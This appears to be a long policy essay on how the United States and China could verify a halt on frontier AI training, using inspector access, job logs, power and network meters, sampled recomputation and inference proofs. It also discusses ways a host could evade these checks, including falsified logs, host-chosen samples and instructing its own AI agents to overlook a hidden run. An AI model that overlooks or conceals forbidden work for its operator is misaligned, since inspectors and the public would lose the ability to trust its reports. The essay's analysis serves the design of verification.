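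Even a modest programme of visits makes false entries risky. If a government declares 100 data centres and lies about five of them, inspectors who visit 20 at random will reach at least one of the five about 68 per cent of the time, though they still have to recognise the lie. But if the government trains its model at a 101st site that it has not declared, no number of visits to the other 100 will find it, which is the gap that Iraq used. A declaration still helps a little in this case, because an intelligence service that finds a large undeclared data centre no longer has to prove what the chips inside are doing.

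Exposing a false declaration is also of limited use if nobody acts on it. Inspectors had exposed North Korea's first nuclear declaration as false within a year or so. The country then threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Security Council failed to make it comply. North Korea agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its main nuclear site, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A training halt might not allow inspectors even a year, since a state with enough hidden chips could finish a forbidden run in weeks.

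A government's past declarations keep some value after it stops making new ones. By late June 2026, Iran had not told the IAEA how much of its enriched uranium had survived American and Israeli attacks, or where it was. Kelly (2026) reports in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that the agency still had a pre-conflict estimate of 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said the first goal of a visit would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Inspectors could check for missing material only because they had measured and sealed the uranium earlier.

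No international body holds a comparable record of AI chips. If governments first declare their chips when a halt begins, a state that wants to cheat can hide some beforehand and leave them out. Registering chips as they leave the factory would make this harder, and governments could start before they agree on any limit to training.

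## Getting inspectors into a rival country

A government that doubts a rival's declaration will want to send its own inspectors, but the methods it uses at home do not help much. Under international law, a state may not exercise police powers on another state's territory without permission, a rule that an international court stated in the *Lotus* case of 1927. An FTC investigator who tried to search a data centre in Shenzhen would break Chinese law.

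An American court can order a company that does business in the United States to hand over documents it keeps abroad, and can fine the company if it refuses. But Chinese law often forbids the company to comply. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and the securities law forbids foreign regulators to gather evidence directly in China. A company that cannot obey both governments will probably obey the one that can arrest its executives. A Chinese developer with no American office, customers or investors can ignore the American order.

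Foreign inspectors need the host government's consent to enter a country. Governments have obtained it by threatening to close a market, offering the same inspection rights in return, or joining an agency whose rules bind every member.

### Threatening to close a market

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its staff read an auditor's working papers, which record how the auditor checked a client's accounts, and question the people who wrote them. For more than a decade China blocked these inspections, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2015 the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks each paid $500,000 to settle charges that they had withheld papers from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the PCAOB still could not inspect them.

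Congress responded to refusals with a law in December 2020. It requires the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB has been unable to inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row, which Congress later cut to two. More than 200 companies were at risk of a ban. On 26 August 2022 Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and question anyone involved.

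More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn inspecting KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and in December the board announced that it had obtained complete access. The inspectors examined four audits at each firm and found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight. In those seven, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the client's accounts might still have been accurate. The PCAOB's chair called the rate unacceptable but said first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. In 2023 the board fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in total because staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

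By the end of 2025 the PCAOB had not reversed its finding that it had access. It can do so in any year that China obstructs its work, which would restart the two-year clock. The arrangement also depends on American politics. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the measure failed in the Senate.

This is the best evidence that outside pressure can open Chinese records, since China ended a decade of refusal within two years of a credible threat. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs, but leaving also kept their auditors' papers away from American inspectors. A government could likewise keep a laboratory with a secret training project out of foreign markets and open the others to inspectors. The two sides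 also described the access differently. China's securities regulator said that the Americans would obtain papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews. An engineer would be unlikely to disclose a forbidden training run with an official present.

American officials also visit Chinese buyers of sensitive goods for what the Commerce Department calls end-use checks. Under a 2004 understanding, the department asks China's commerce ministry to arrange each visit, and the ministry sends someone along. The American officer confirms that the equipment is at the stated address and that the buyer is using it as promised. After a long period without visits, the department put 33 Chinese organisations on its list of unverified buyers in February 2022. One of them, the drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics, lost more than a fifth of its market value. That October the department announced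 that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the buyer would go on the unverified list, and after another 60 days it could face much stricter export controls. China allowed checks again, and in December the department removed about 25 Chinese names from the list.

An end-use check is probably the closest existing equivalent to an American inspector counting AI chips in a Chinese data centre. However, it covers only goods that the United States controls, which excludes Chinese-made chips, and officers may not know where smuggled chips are. They also have no right to see what a chip is calculating. Advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to move equipment back to the declared address.

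The leverage behind such checks may be shrinking. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders had been few as the country developed its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Threatening to withhold a chip has little effect if the buyer does not want it. The Commerce Department also tightened its restrictions on advanced chips that month, and every sale it blocks removes an occasion for a visit. China has leverage too, since its export controls on rare earths cut supplies to the United States and other countries in 2025, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It could threaten to cut supplies again unless Chinese inspectors were allowed into American laboratories.

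### Exchanging inspectors with a treaty partner

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors at a missile factory in the other's territory. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that thirty Americans lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah, which had made rocket motors for a banned American missile.

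The Americans were looking for the SS-20, which the treaty banned. Votkinsk still made a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted, and one stage of it looked much like a stage of the SS-20. The inspectors measured vehicles large enough to hold a missile, X-rayed missile canisters and could look inside eight of them a year. They had no right to walk through the workshops. Even so, the X-ray machine worried the Soviets, because it might reveal more than the treaty required. In March 1990, while the two sides were still arguing over how to operate it, the plant sent out three missiles without letting the Americans scan them.

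Guarding the gate worked for missiles because they have to leave their factory by road. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could count the chips going in and out, which would help keep a chip register accurate. But a company can train a model without moving anything through the gate, and can send the finished weights down a cable, so partners need to go inside to confirm that training has stopped.

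New START, the American–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, let each country send inspectors to the other's weapons sites. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Inspectors landed in the host country before naming the base they would visit, and the host then had to stop moving missiles there. The host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. They picked one missile, and the host opened it with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections under the treaty.

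Eighteen visits a year, or about one every 20 days, were enough for missiles because a country needs months or years to build a substantial force in secret. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a data centre with 100,000 chips about as fast as an H100 could reach in under three hours. Occasional visits to verify a training halt could therefore only supplement resident inspectors or a continuous record of what the chips do.

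### Working through an international agency

Reciprocal inspection gets unwieldy as more countries join, since a hundred states inspecting each other would form 4,950 pairs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied a database of 33 treaties and found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. The growing number of pairs may explain this difference. An institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda.

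International agencies settle most of the terms of entry in advance. The OPCW sends each member a list of proposed inspectors. The government has 30 days to reject names, and must then give the accepted inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. The inspectors have legal immunity for their work, and the host may not search their papers. Under the Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors get visas valid for at least a year. They can usually ask to enter a declared location with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. These rules stop a government from delaying every visit with paperwork, although it can still cause some obstruction by rejecting individual inspectors. China has received hundreds of OPCW inspections, so having foreign inspectors in its factories would not be new.

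The agencies must also persuade companies and governments that their secrets will be protected. The OPCW classifies what it collects, limits who may read it, and makes its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) notes that the IAEA also keeps states' declarations confidential, and suggests that AI developers could submit inventories of their hardware on the same terms. The paper rates the idea as hard to carry out for now, because no central body exists to receive the inventories. Because of this confidentiality, outsiders must take an agency's conclusion largely on trust, as readers of METR's redacted report did.

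Even the United States has limited what international inspectors may see. Its law implementing the chemical weapons treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and its Additional Protocol lets the government exclude sites for the same reason. China would presumably want similar exemptions in an AI agreement.

Inspections would be harder to staff for AI than for chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave, so two inspectors at each of 100 data centres would require 1,000 staff, ten times the OPCW's inspectorate. If all of them earned $500,000, they would cost $500 million a year, about the price of 16,000 H100s. Governments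 that want a halt could afford this, and many of the inspectors could be technicians on lower pay. It may be harder to find enough experts whom both the United States and China accept.

| | Market pressure | Treaty partners | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | PCAOB inspections, end-use checks | INF, New START | IAEA, OPCW |
| Why the host agrees | It wants to keep a market or a supplier | It gains the same rights abroad | The rules bind other members too |
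| Who inspects | A foreign regulator | The rival government | Staff from many countries |
| Main weakness for a training halt | The most sensitive projects can leave the market | The inspectors may also be spies | Members can limit its powers and staff |

### How governments end access

None of these arrangements can force a government to keep admitting inspectors. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's sites under New START, their nuclear arms treaty, in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions on visas and flights prevented its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 after fifteen years in force, and inspections took place only in the first nine. The two sides had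 agreed on inspection procedures in great detail, but inspections still did not resume as the wider relationship collapsed.

North Korea has expelled the IAEA twice. It ordered inspectors out in December 2002, while restarting the reactor it had frozen under its 1994 deal with the United States, and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. It readmitted inspectors in 2007, expelled them again in April 2009 and tested a nuclear weapon that May. The agency has since had to rely mainly on satellite images.

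Iran cut back access in stages. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and took down 27 of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022. In September 2023 it excluded about a third of the agency's core team in Iran, using its right to refuse individual inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left in early July. An agreement in September allowed visits to some undamaged sites, but Iran declared it void in November.

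After more fighting in 2026, the agency's director general said in June that a new deal would give inspectors access. By then, inspectors had not checked the enriched uranium that most worried other governments for a year. Iran's leaders could argue that cooperating had not protected the country from attack, and another government might draw the same conclusion when deciding whether to reveal where its data centres are.

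The parties to an AI agreement would have even less time to respond to an expulsion. The data centre of 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than twelve days, possibly before diplomats had settled a dispute over visas. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusals to cooperate as violations. If any interruption of access were treated the same way, penalties could begin automatically unless the chips were visibly switched off. Each side would then need to be sure that the other could not cause an interruption itself, for instance by refusing to let its own inspectors travel.

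### Inspecting a whole laboratory

In the most ambitious plan for reciprocal access, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier AI companies. Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, proposed this "whole-lab inspection" in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026).

The inspectors could read, but not change, a company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would work beside the staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine equipment. They would see about as much as the company's head of information security does. To get through so much material, they could direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted models from elsewhere, to search for possible violations.

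This access could support much more specific rules than a complete halt. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether each one is improving a model's capabilities. They could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and stop them from starting training runs. They could also examine the data used in post-training, and permit work on safety or medicine while forbidding general improvements in coding.

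Choussat and Khoja think none of this needs new technology, because the companies already collect the records. They write that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and that companies constantly save logs of their experiments and computing jobs. In their view, sceptics have confused verification in general with verification that protects every secret. Inspectors may need special chips if they must confirm what a data centre is doing without learning anything else, but they need them less if they can read the logs and question the engineers.

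This is a good point, and it fits Scher and Thiergart's judgment that visits could often replace technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors with access to a whole laboratory are also harder to deceive than inspectors who see only one log. To hide a large training run from them, a company would have to keep its code, messages, chip records and employees' accounts consistent every day.

The plan is weaker where inspectors depend on the host's tools. A company that wanted to hide a run could instruct its AI agents to overlook it. Inspectors would be safer bringing their own model, but the host might fear that the model would send out what it read. The two sides could probably agree on a model that both had examined and run it on an isolated computer. But examining a model for hidden behaviour is an unsolved problem, so at least this part of the plan would benefit from new technology.

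To find undeclared laboratories, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip manufacturers' production and sales records with the declared sites, and check satellite images and electricity use. They are confident that large projects would be hard to hide. That confidence is easier to justify for chips from Taiwan than for chips China makes itself.

### The claim that secrets already leak

Choussat and Khoja argue that AI companies have few secrets to lose from such openness, though it would normally alarm them. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware on its way to a data centre. They conclude that if a country were racing ahead, its methods would soon reach its rival anyway, so inspection would not change much.

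They do not measure how much leaks now. A spy gets fragments, at some risk of being caught, and may not know which of a hundred ideas worked. An inspector with the whole code history and the records of failed experiments would learn much more, legally and every day. Failed experiments are especially valuable to a rival because they show it what not to use its chips on. The country with better methods also has more to lose from leaks.

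While a halt holds, neither country can use the other's methods in a large training run, so what inspectors learn about those methods is mostly a risk for later. If the halt collapses, the side that learned more restarts in a better position, which might even give it a reason to let the halt collapse. Model weights are the most valuable thing a company owns and could be used immediately, but inspectors would not need to copy them. An agreement could keep the weights out of reach and still let inspectors read the job logs.

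### Spying, military work and unequal openness

Governments have used inspections for espionage. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. The inspectors had left Iraq the previous month, shortly before American and British air strikes, and the UN later replaced their organisation with a new one. The Chinese government would remember this if Americans asked to read a Chinese laboratory's messages.

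Some officials favor even safety talks because of what the talks might reveal. In July 2026, former American officials argued that an AI dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That insight would put China at a disadvantage. Using agency staff from neutral countries reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, since intelligence services can recruit them too.

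Military work makes it harder to admit a rival's inspectors. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and China's government has long encouraged civilian companies to serve its armed forces. A Chinese inspector who could read every internal message at one of these American companies could learn what the American military wanted from it. Companies could move military work to separate buildings that are excluded from inspection, but even 5,000 chips in one of those buildings would be enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit within days.

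Nuclear safeguards agreements have a gap of this kind, because they let a state withdraw uranium from inspection for certain military uses, such as submarine fuel. An AI agreement could tolerate a similar exception only if it capped the number of chips in excluded buildings and let inspectors monitor the gates, as at Votkinsk. For a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap would have to be very small. A country might then have no secure way to run military AI, so this objection may be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than commercial secrecy.

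China would give up more secrecy than the United States by accepting the same number of inspectors. The United States has a free press, public court cases and whistleblowers who can reach Congress, so China can already learn a lot about American companies without sending anyone. The Soviet Union raised this objection in 1955, when it rejected President Eisenhower's proposal for mutual reconnaissance flights as a plan for spying. However, American companies would probably reveal more valuable technical methods than Chinese companies would.

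Equal quotas also do not guarantee equally useful inspections. An American engineer can usually discuss unclassified subjects with a visiting inspector without fearing prison, but a Chinese engineer may fear prosecution under the counter-espionage law, which China broadened in 2023. American inspectors might therefore need stronger protections for witnesses, while Chinese inspectors might want a guarantee that a company cannot sue to keep them out. The treaty could grant each side different rights, as long as both learned roughly what they needed to know.

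### Managed access

Arms-control negotiators have usually answered these objections with managed access. The host lets inspectors into a sensitive place but limits what they can see, and must then find another way to answer their questions. The chemical weapons treaty lists several methods for challenge inspections:

- The host may remove confidential papers and put covers, called shrouds, over equipment.
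- Inspectors may choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random instead of entering all of them.
- In exceptional cases, only certain members of the team may enter a sensitive area.
- The host may log off computers and turn off screens.

The two sides can agree on a route through the building, and each can vet the people who will walk it. Under New START, warheads could be covered successfully because inspectors only needed to count them. Covers would also suit an AI data centre if the inspectors were counting chips, since they would not need to know how the network is laid out or whose name is on a server.

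Logging off the computers, though, would prevent inspectors from learning what the machines are calculating, which is the purpose of the inspection. The host would have to hide only some of the information on the screen. Inspectors could use a dedicated computer in a guarded room, with no phones and no way to make copies. They might see when each job started, how many chips it used and whether it changed a model's weights, but not the customer's name or the code. The PCAOB accepted a mild version of this in China, where its staff could view certain personal information but not take it away.

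Each restriction on inspectors makes cheating a little easier. If the host may hide the code of any job it calls military, a cheating host will call its forbidden run military. Inspectors therefore need some way to challenge that label, such as sending in one cleared colleague to read the code and report only whether it trains a model.

Managed access is much easier under a complete halt than under the finer rules that Choussat and Khoja have in mind. If all large training must stop, inspectors can look for prohibited activity without seeing most of a company's secrets. If some research may continue, they have to understand it well enough to tell whether it is permitted, and in doing so they learn most of what the company wanted to protect.

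### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but neither had agreed to stop any training or to let the other carry out inspections.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. During President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the White House and China's State Council. The statements are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".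 Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The press has compared the US-China incident channel to a nuclear hotline. In remarks the Treasury released on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models, but he gave no start date and did not explain how alerts would work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Six days later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also plan to exchange methods for testing models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary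 Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent told Reuters, as AsiaOne reported. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement would be very difficult to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's. The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's appeal does not mean that China would accept inspectors, and no public statement from either government suggests that it would.

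A hotline depends on each government to report its own accidents. It gives the other side no right to inspect, and a state secretly training a model would have no reason to use it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, list mistrust and accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to even this limited cooperation. Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments last among his three steps for pacing AI, and names verification as one of the challenges of such coordination.

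The channel could still become useful for inspection. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, and these soon carried the formal notifications that the INF Treaty required, including notices of coming inspections. An AI channel could start by carrying chip inventories for a few data centres, or arrangements for a trial visit to one site in each country. The two governments are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In the Cold War case, American inspectors did not arrive at Votkinsk until 1988, 25 years after Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline.

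## Checking known computers and research staff

Suppose a country has agreed to stop training but still lets companies serve their existing models. One of its declared data centres holds 100,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100, and inspectors inside the building need to know what the chips are calculating. A regulator from that country and an inspector from a rival country can ask for the same logs, bills and interviews, but the regulator can rely on them far more.

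### Records a regulator can use

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what a company's job log would have to contain. Every chip-hour would belong to an entry in a database. The entry for a research job would list its owner, code and data, and link it to any AI agent that started it. The entry for an inference job would identify the customer's account, the model and the amount of text, and record whether the output is later used in training, so that an auditor can track where it goes.

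The regulator can compare a company's log with electricity readings, cloud bills and the testimony of the engineers who schedule jobs. To hide a run, the company would have to falsify the log and hope that none of these sources contradicts it. Forging the records is a crime, so anyone asked to help has a reason to refuse.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too easy to cheat when companies are under pressure to evade a slowdown. They estimate that with extra measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent. At the example data centre, 6 per cent of a month's chip time is enough for 16 times the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so such an audit suits a slowdown better than a complete halt.

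Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI development needs such an audit, including rules that never mention compute. For example, if a company must wait before using a new model internally, an auditor has to confirm that none of the company's chips are running the model early. The company's account of its chips therefore has to be complete as well as correct.

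### Evidence an inspector can control

When an inspector suspects the state, matching figures from the electricity company, the cloud provider and the data centre are weak evidence, because officials could have made all three produce them.

Trager (2025) distinguishes checking a system you control from checking one that somebody else operates (*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*). A foreign inspector has the second task, which involves all the technical problems of the first as well as the problem of trust. The inspector can reduce the trust problem by controlling the seals, the meters and the computers that analyse the results.

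The host will worry that the inspector's equipment is being used to spy. Arms-control engineers partly solve this by having one side supply several identical devices and the other choose at random which to install and which to take apart. A supplier who had tampered with all of them would probably get caught. After an inspection, the installed device can stay in the building so that no data leaves with it.

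Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and the technical ones differ in how much trust they require. Security features inside a chip give the closest view of what it does, but they require trust in whoever designed and made the chip, and states may have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters sit outside the chips, so engineers could add them to existing data centres.

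Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. If three independent layers each missed a breach 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. But adding layers does not help much if the same ministry can defeat all three at once.

### Counts, seals and cameras

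According to Scher and Thiergart, chip counts and cameras would mainly serve to ensure that declared chips do not leave. Inspectors should also test some chips with a calculation whose answer and running time they already know, because a case with the right label may contain something else.

Seals work best on chips that are switched off. An inspector can disconnect a rack from power, close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a mark, and check the seal a month later, without having to interpret what the chips were calculating. Technicians will need to replace faulty parts in racks that stay in use, so inspectors would have to be present or review the camera footage each time.

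Verifiers could also estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to a server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives within five milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is probably no more than 500 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone could extract the chip's secret identifying key and use it to reply from elsewhere. The method would spare the host some visits, but most existing chips would need to be replaced or fitted with an extra processor.

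### Power and network measurements

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the example data centre could use about 70 megawatts for its chips alone. If the halt requires every chip to be off, an inspector can confirm it with their own meter, provided they have traced every cable into the building. If inference continues, the meter is less useful, because an error of 1 per cent would conceal 1,000 working chips, which could together reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under twelve days.

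A power meter also shows little about what the chips are being used for. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would struggle to tell training from inference by power use if a state were trying to mislead them. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record the power use of known jobs and compare later readings with it. Baker and colleagues would instead use the meter to estimate the chips' total work and check whether the declared jobs add up to it. This requires engineers to predict how much power an efficient version of each job should draw, which is still an open problem.

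Training and inference differ more in their network traffic. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange large updates to the model every few seconds, while a chip serving customers mainly sends and receives text. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider limits on network speed especially promising. Inspectors might allow fast connections within each group of 128 chips but only a slow connection from the group to everything else.

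If a model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, sending one full update over a connection limited to 10 million bytes a second would take about 28 hours. The same connection could carry more than a million words of text a second, so most customers would not notice the limit, though video would be a problem. Scher and Thiergart think such a limit needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to a company's code.

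The limit would not stop all training. Researchers already know how to compress updates and send them less often, and one group of 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about 90 days. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests other measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that no partly trained model survives. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around any one of them, unless AI rapidly speeds up the research, which the companies are trying to automate. The measures might also take about a year to put in place.

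### Recomputing a sample of the work

The most direct test of a job log is to repeat some of the work and see whether the results match. *If you can't trust then verify* and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describe similar procedures, which combine into roughly these steps:

1. A tap on the network records what goes into and out of each group of chips. It also computes a digital fingerprint of the data.
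2. The owner keeps the inputs in the building for an agreed period and gives the inspector a general description of each job.
3. The inspector chooses which outputs to check, at random or for any other reason.
4. The owner sends the model and the inputs to an isolated computer inside the data centre, which repeats the calculation.
5. The inspector learns whether the new output matches the fingerprint, but does not see the model or the customer's text.

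The owner must create the fingerprint before learning which job the inspector has chosen. Otherwise, the owner could prepare a harmless job and fingerprint that instead. A match confirms only that the declared program ran. The inspector still needs a reason to believe that the program was inference, for instance because it used an approved version of the software and a model whose weights had not changed since the halt began.

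Chips do not always produce identical results from the same calculation, because they may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. An inspector who demanded an exact match would accuse honest operators, but allowing large differences would make cheating easier. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control these variations. They also want tests for programs and data designed to pass a partial check.

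Repeating 1 per cent of the work would take about 1,000 extra chips in the example data centre. They would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price of an H100, compared with $3.1 billion for all the declared chips. Trust may be harder to obtain than money, because the host must believe that the isolated computer will not leak the host's secrets, and the inspector must believe that it reports real results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Harack and colleagues propose a similar combination of special-purpose hardware in ordinary data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have examined.

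### How many samples are enough

Inspectors can catch fairly small violations without checking everything. Let f be the share of chips doing banned work. A chip chosen at random has a probability of 1 − f of doing permitted work, so the probability that n random choices all miss the violation is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips are doing banned work and the inspector samples 300, the probability of missing it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The size of the data centre hardly matters as long as the sample is a small share of its chips. The table shows how many chips the inspector would need to sample for a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation among 100,000.

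| Share doing banned work | Number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 28 hours | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 12 days | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 116 days | 2,995 |

The inspector must also sample at unpredictable times. All 100,000 chips working together could reach the limit in under three hours, which is about 0.4 per cent of a month. An inspector who took 300 samples on one morning would miss a run that afternoon. Nearly 800 samples at random moments through the month would give the inspector a 95 per cent chance of catching such a run. *If you can't trust then verify* envisages thousands of checks a day, which would be more than enough.

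The formula holds only if the inspector picks the sample. A host who picks it can choose 300 chips that are doing permitted work, so the inspector is certain to miss the violation. But the host may fear that an inspector who chooses freely will target its most secret jobs. To address this, each side could seal a secret number, and they could then add the two numbers to select a job, so that neither could steer the result.

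The reading also has to be authentic. If the inspector recognises banned work with probability s after selecting it, the chance of missing everything is (1 − fs)ⁿ. With the same 300 samples and s = 0.5, the inspector will miss everything about 22 per cent of the time. If the host controls the device and can make every reading look innocent, s is zero and a larger sample does not help.

False alarms can be just as troublesome. If rounding or faulty equipment makes 1 per cent of recomputations fail to match at an honest site, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one mismatch. Inspectors therefore need an agreed way to follow up, such as repeating the job on a second machine, before they accuse anyone.

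### Confirming that chips only run inference

If every chip in the data centre may run only approved models, inspectors can compare each sampled output with a short list of fingerprints, without having to judge whether an experiment is dangerous. The same check can catch some forbidden post-training, even if it happened elsewhere, because an improved model served from this data centre would produce outputs that no approved model could reproduce. It would not catch improvements that do not change the weights, such as better instructions or tools.

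Inspectors may soon be able to check a computer's work without repeating it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that attaches a mathematical proof to a model's answer. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. The proof then shows that those weights produced the answer, without revealing anything about them. Anthropic says such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

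Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 produced proofs for about 110 tokens of output a second, so 1,000 tokens took about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for that model had taken 14.3 hours. An ordinary processor can check a proof in about 17 seconds, but producing one still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

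Proving every answer would take far too much computation. But if an inspector demanded proofs for a random one in 10,000 answers, and each proof took 95 times the normal amount of computation, the extra work would be less than 1 per cent. The system would also need to store enough information to produce a proof after the inspector had chosen an answer. A valid proof would not show what the other chips were doing, so an inspector would have to combine it with power or network measurements that account for those chips.

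Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into verifying only inference, but accepts that this could support a coordinated worldwide pause on training. The alternative is training verification, which would check that permitted training stays within agreed limits. Lui thinks it is probably harder but would let some training continue. Lui also notes growing interest in checking inference first, including in AI 2040, a plan from the AI Futures Project that leaves verified training for later.

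The caution is sensible even if inference-only checks work perfectly. Governments may want to permit training for safety research or medicine, and inspectors who could only recognise inference would have to forbid it or trust the host's account of it. They would also have no tested way to supervise the first training runs after the halt. Even if every chip in the declared data centre ran only inference, approved models could generate training data for a small hidden training project or help design one.

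*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also expresses doubt that high-level figures, such as how compute is split between training and inference, will be enough for verification. Its design would identify which model performed each calculation, so inspectors could enforce rules about particular models and uses.

### The 2026 pilots

Two organisations are now building parts of these systems, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is preparing a pilot of recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for comparing outputs despite small numerical differences. The firm is also working on power analysis and ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped.

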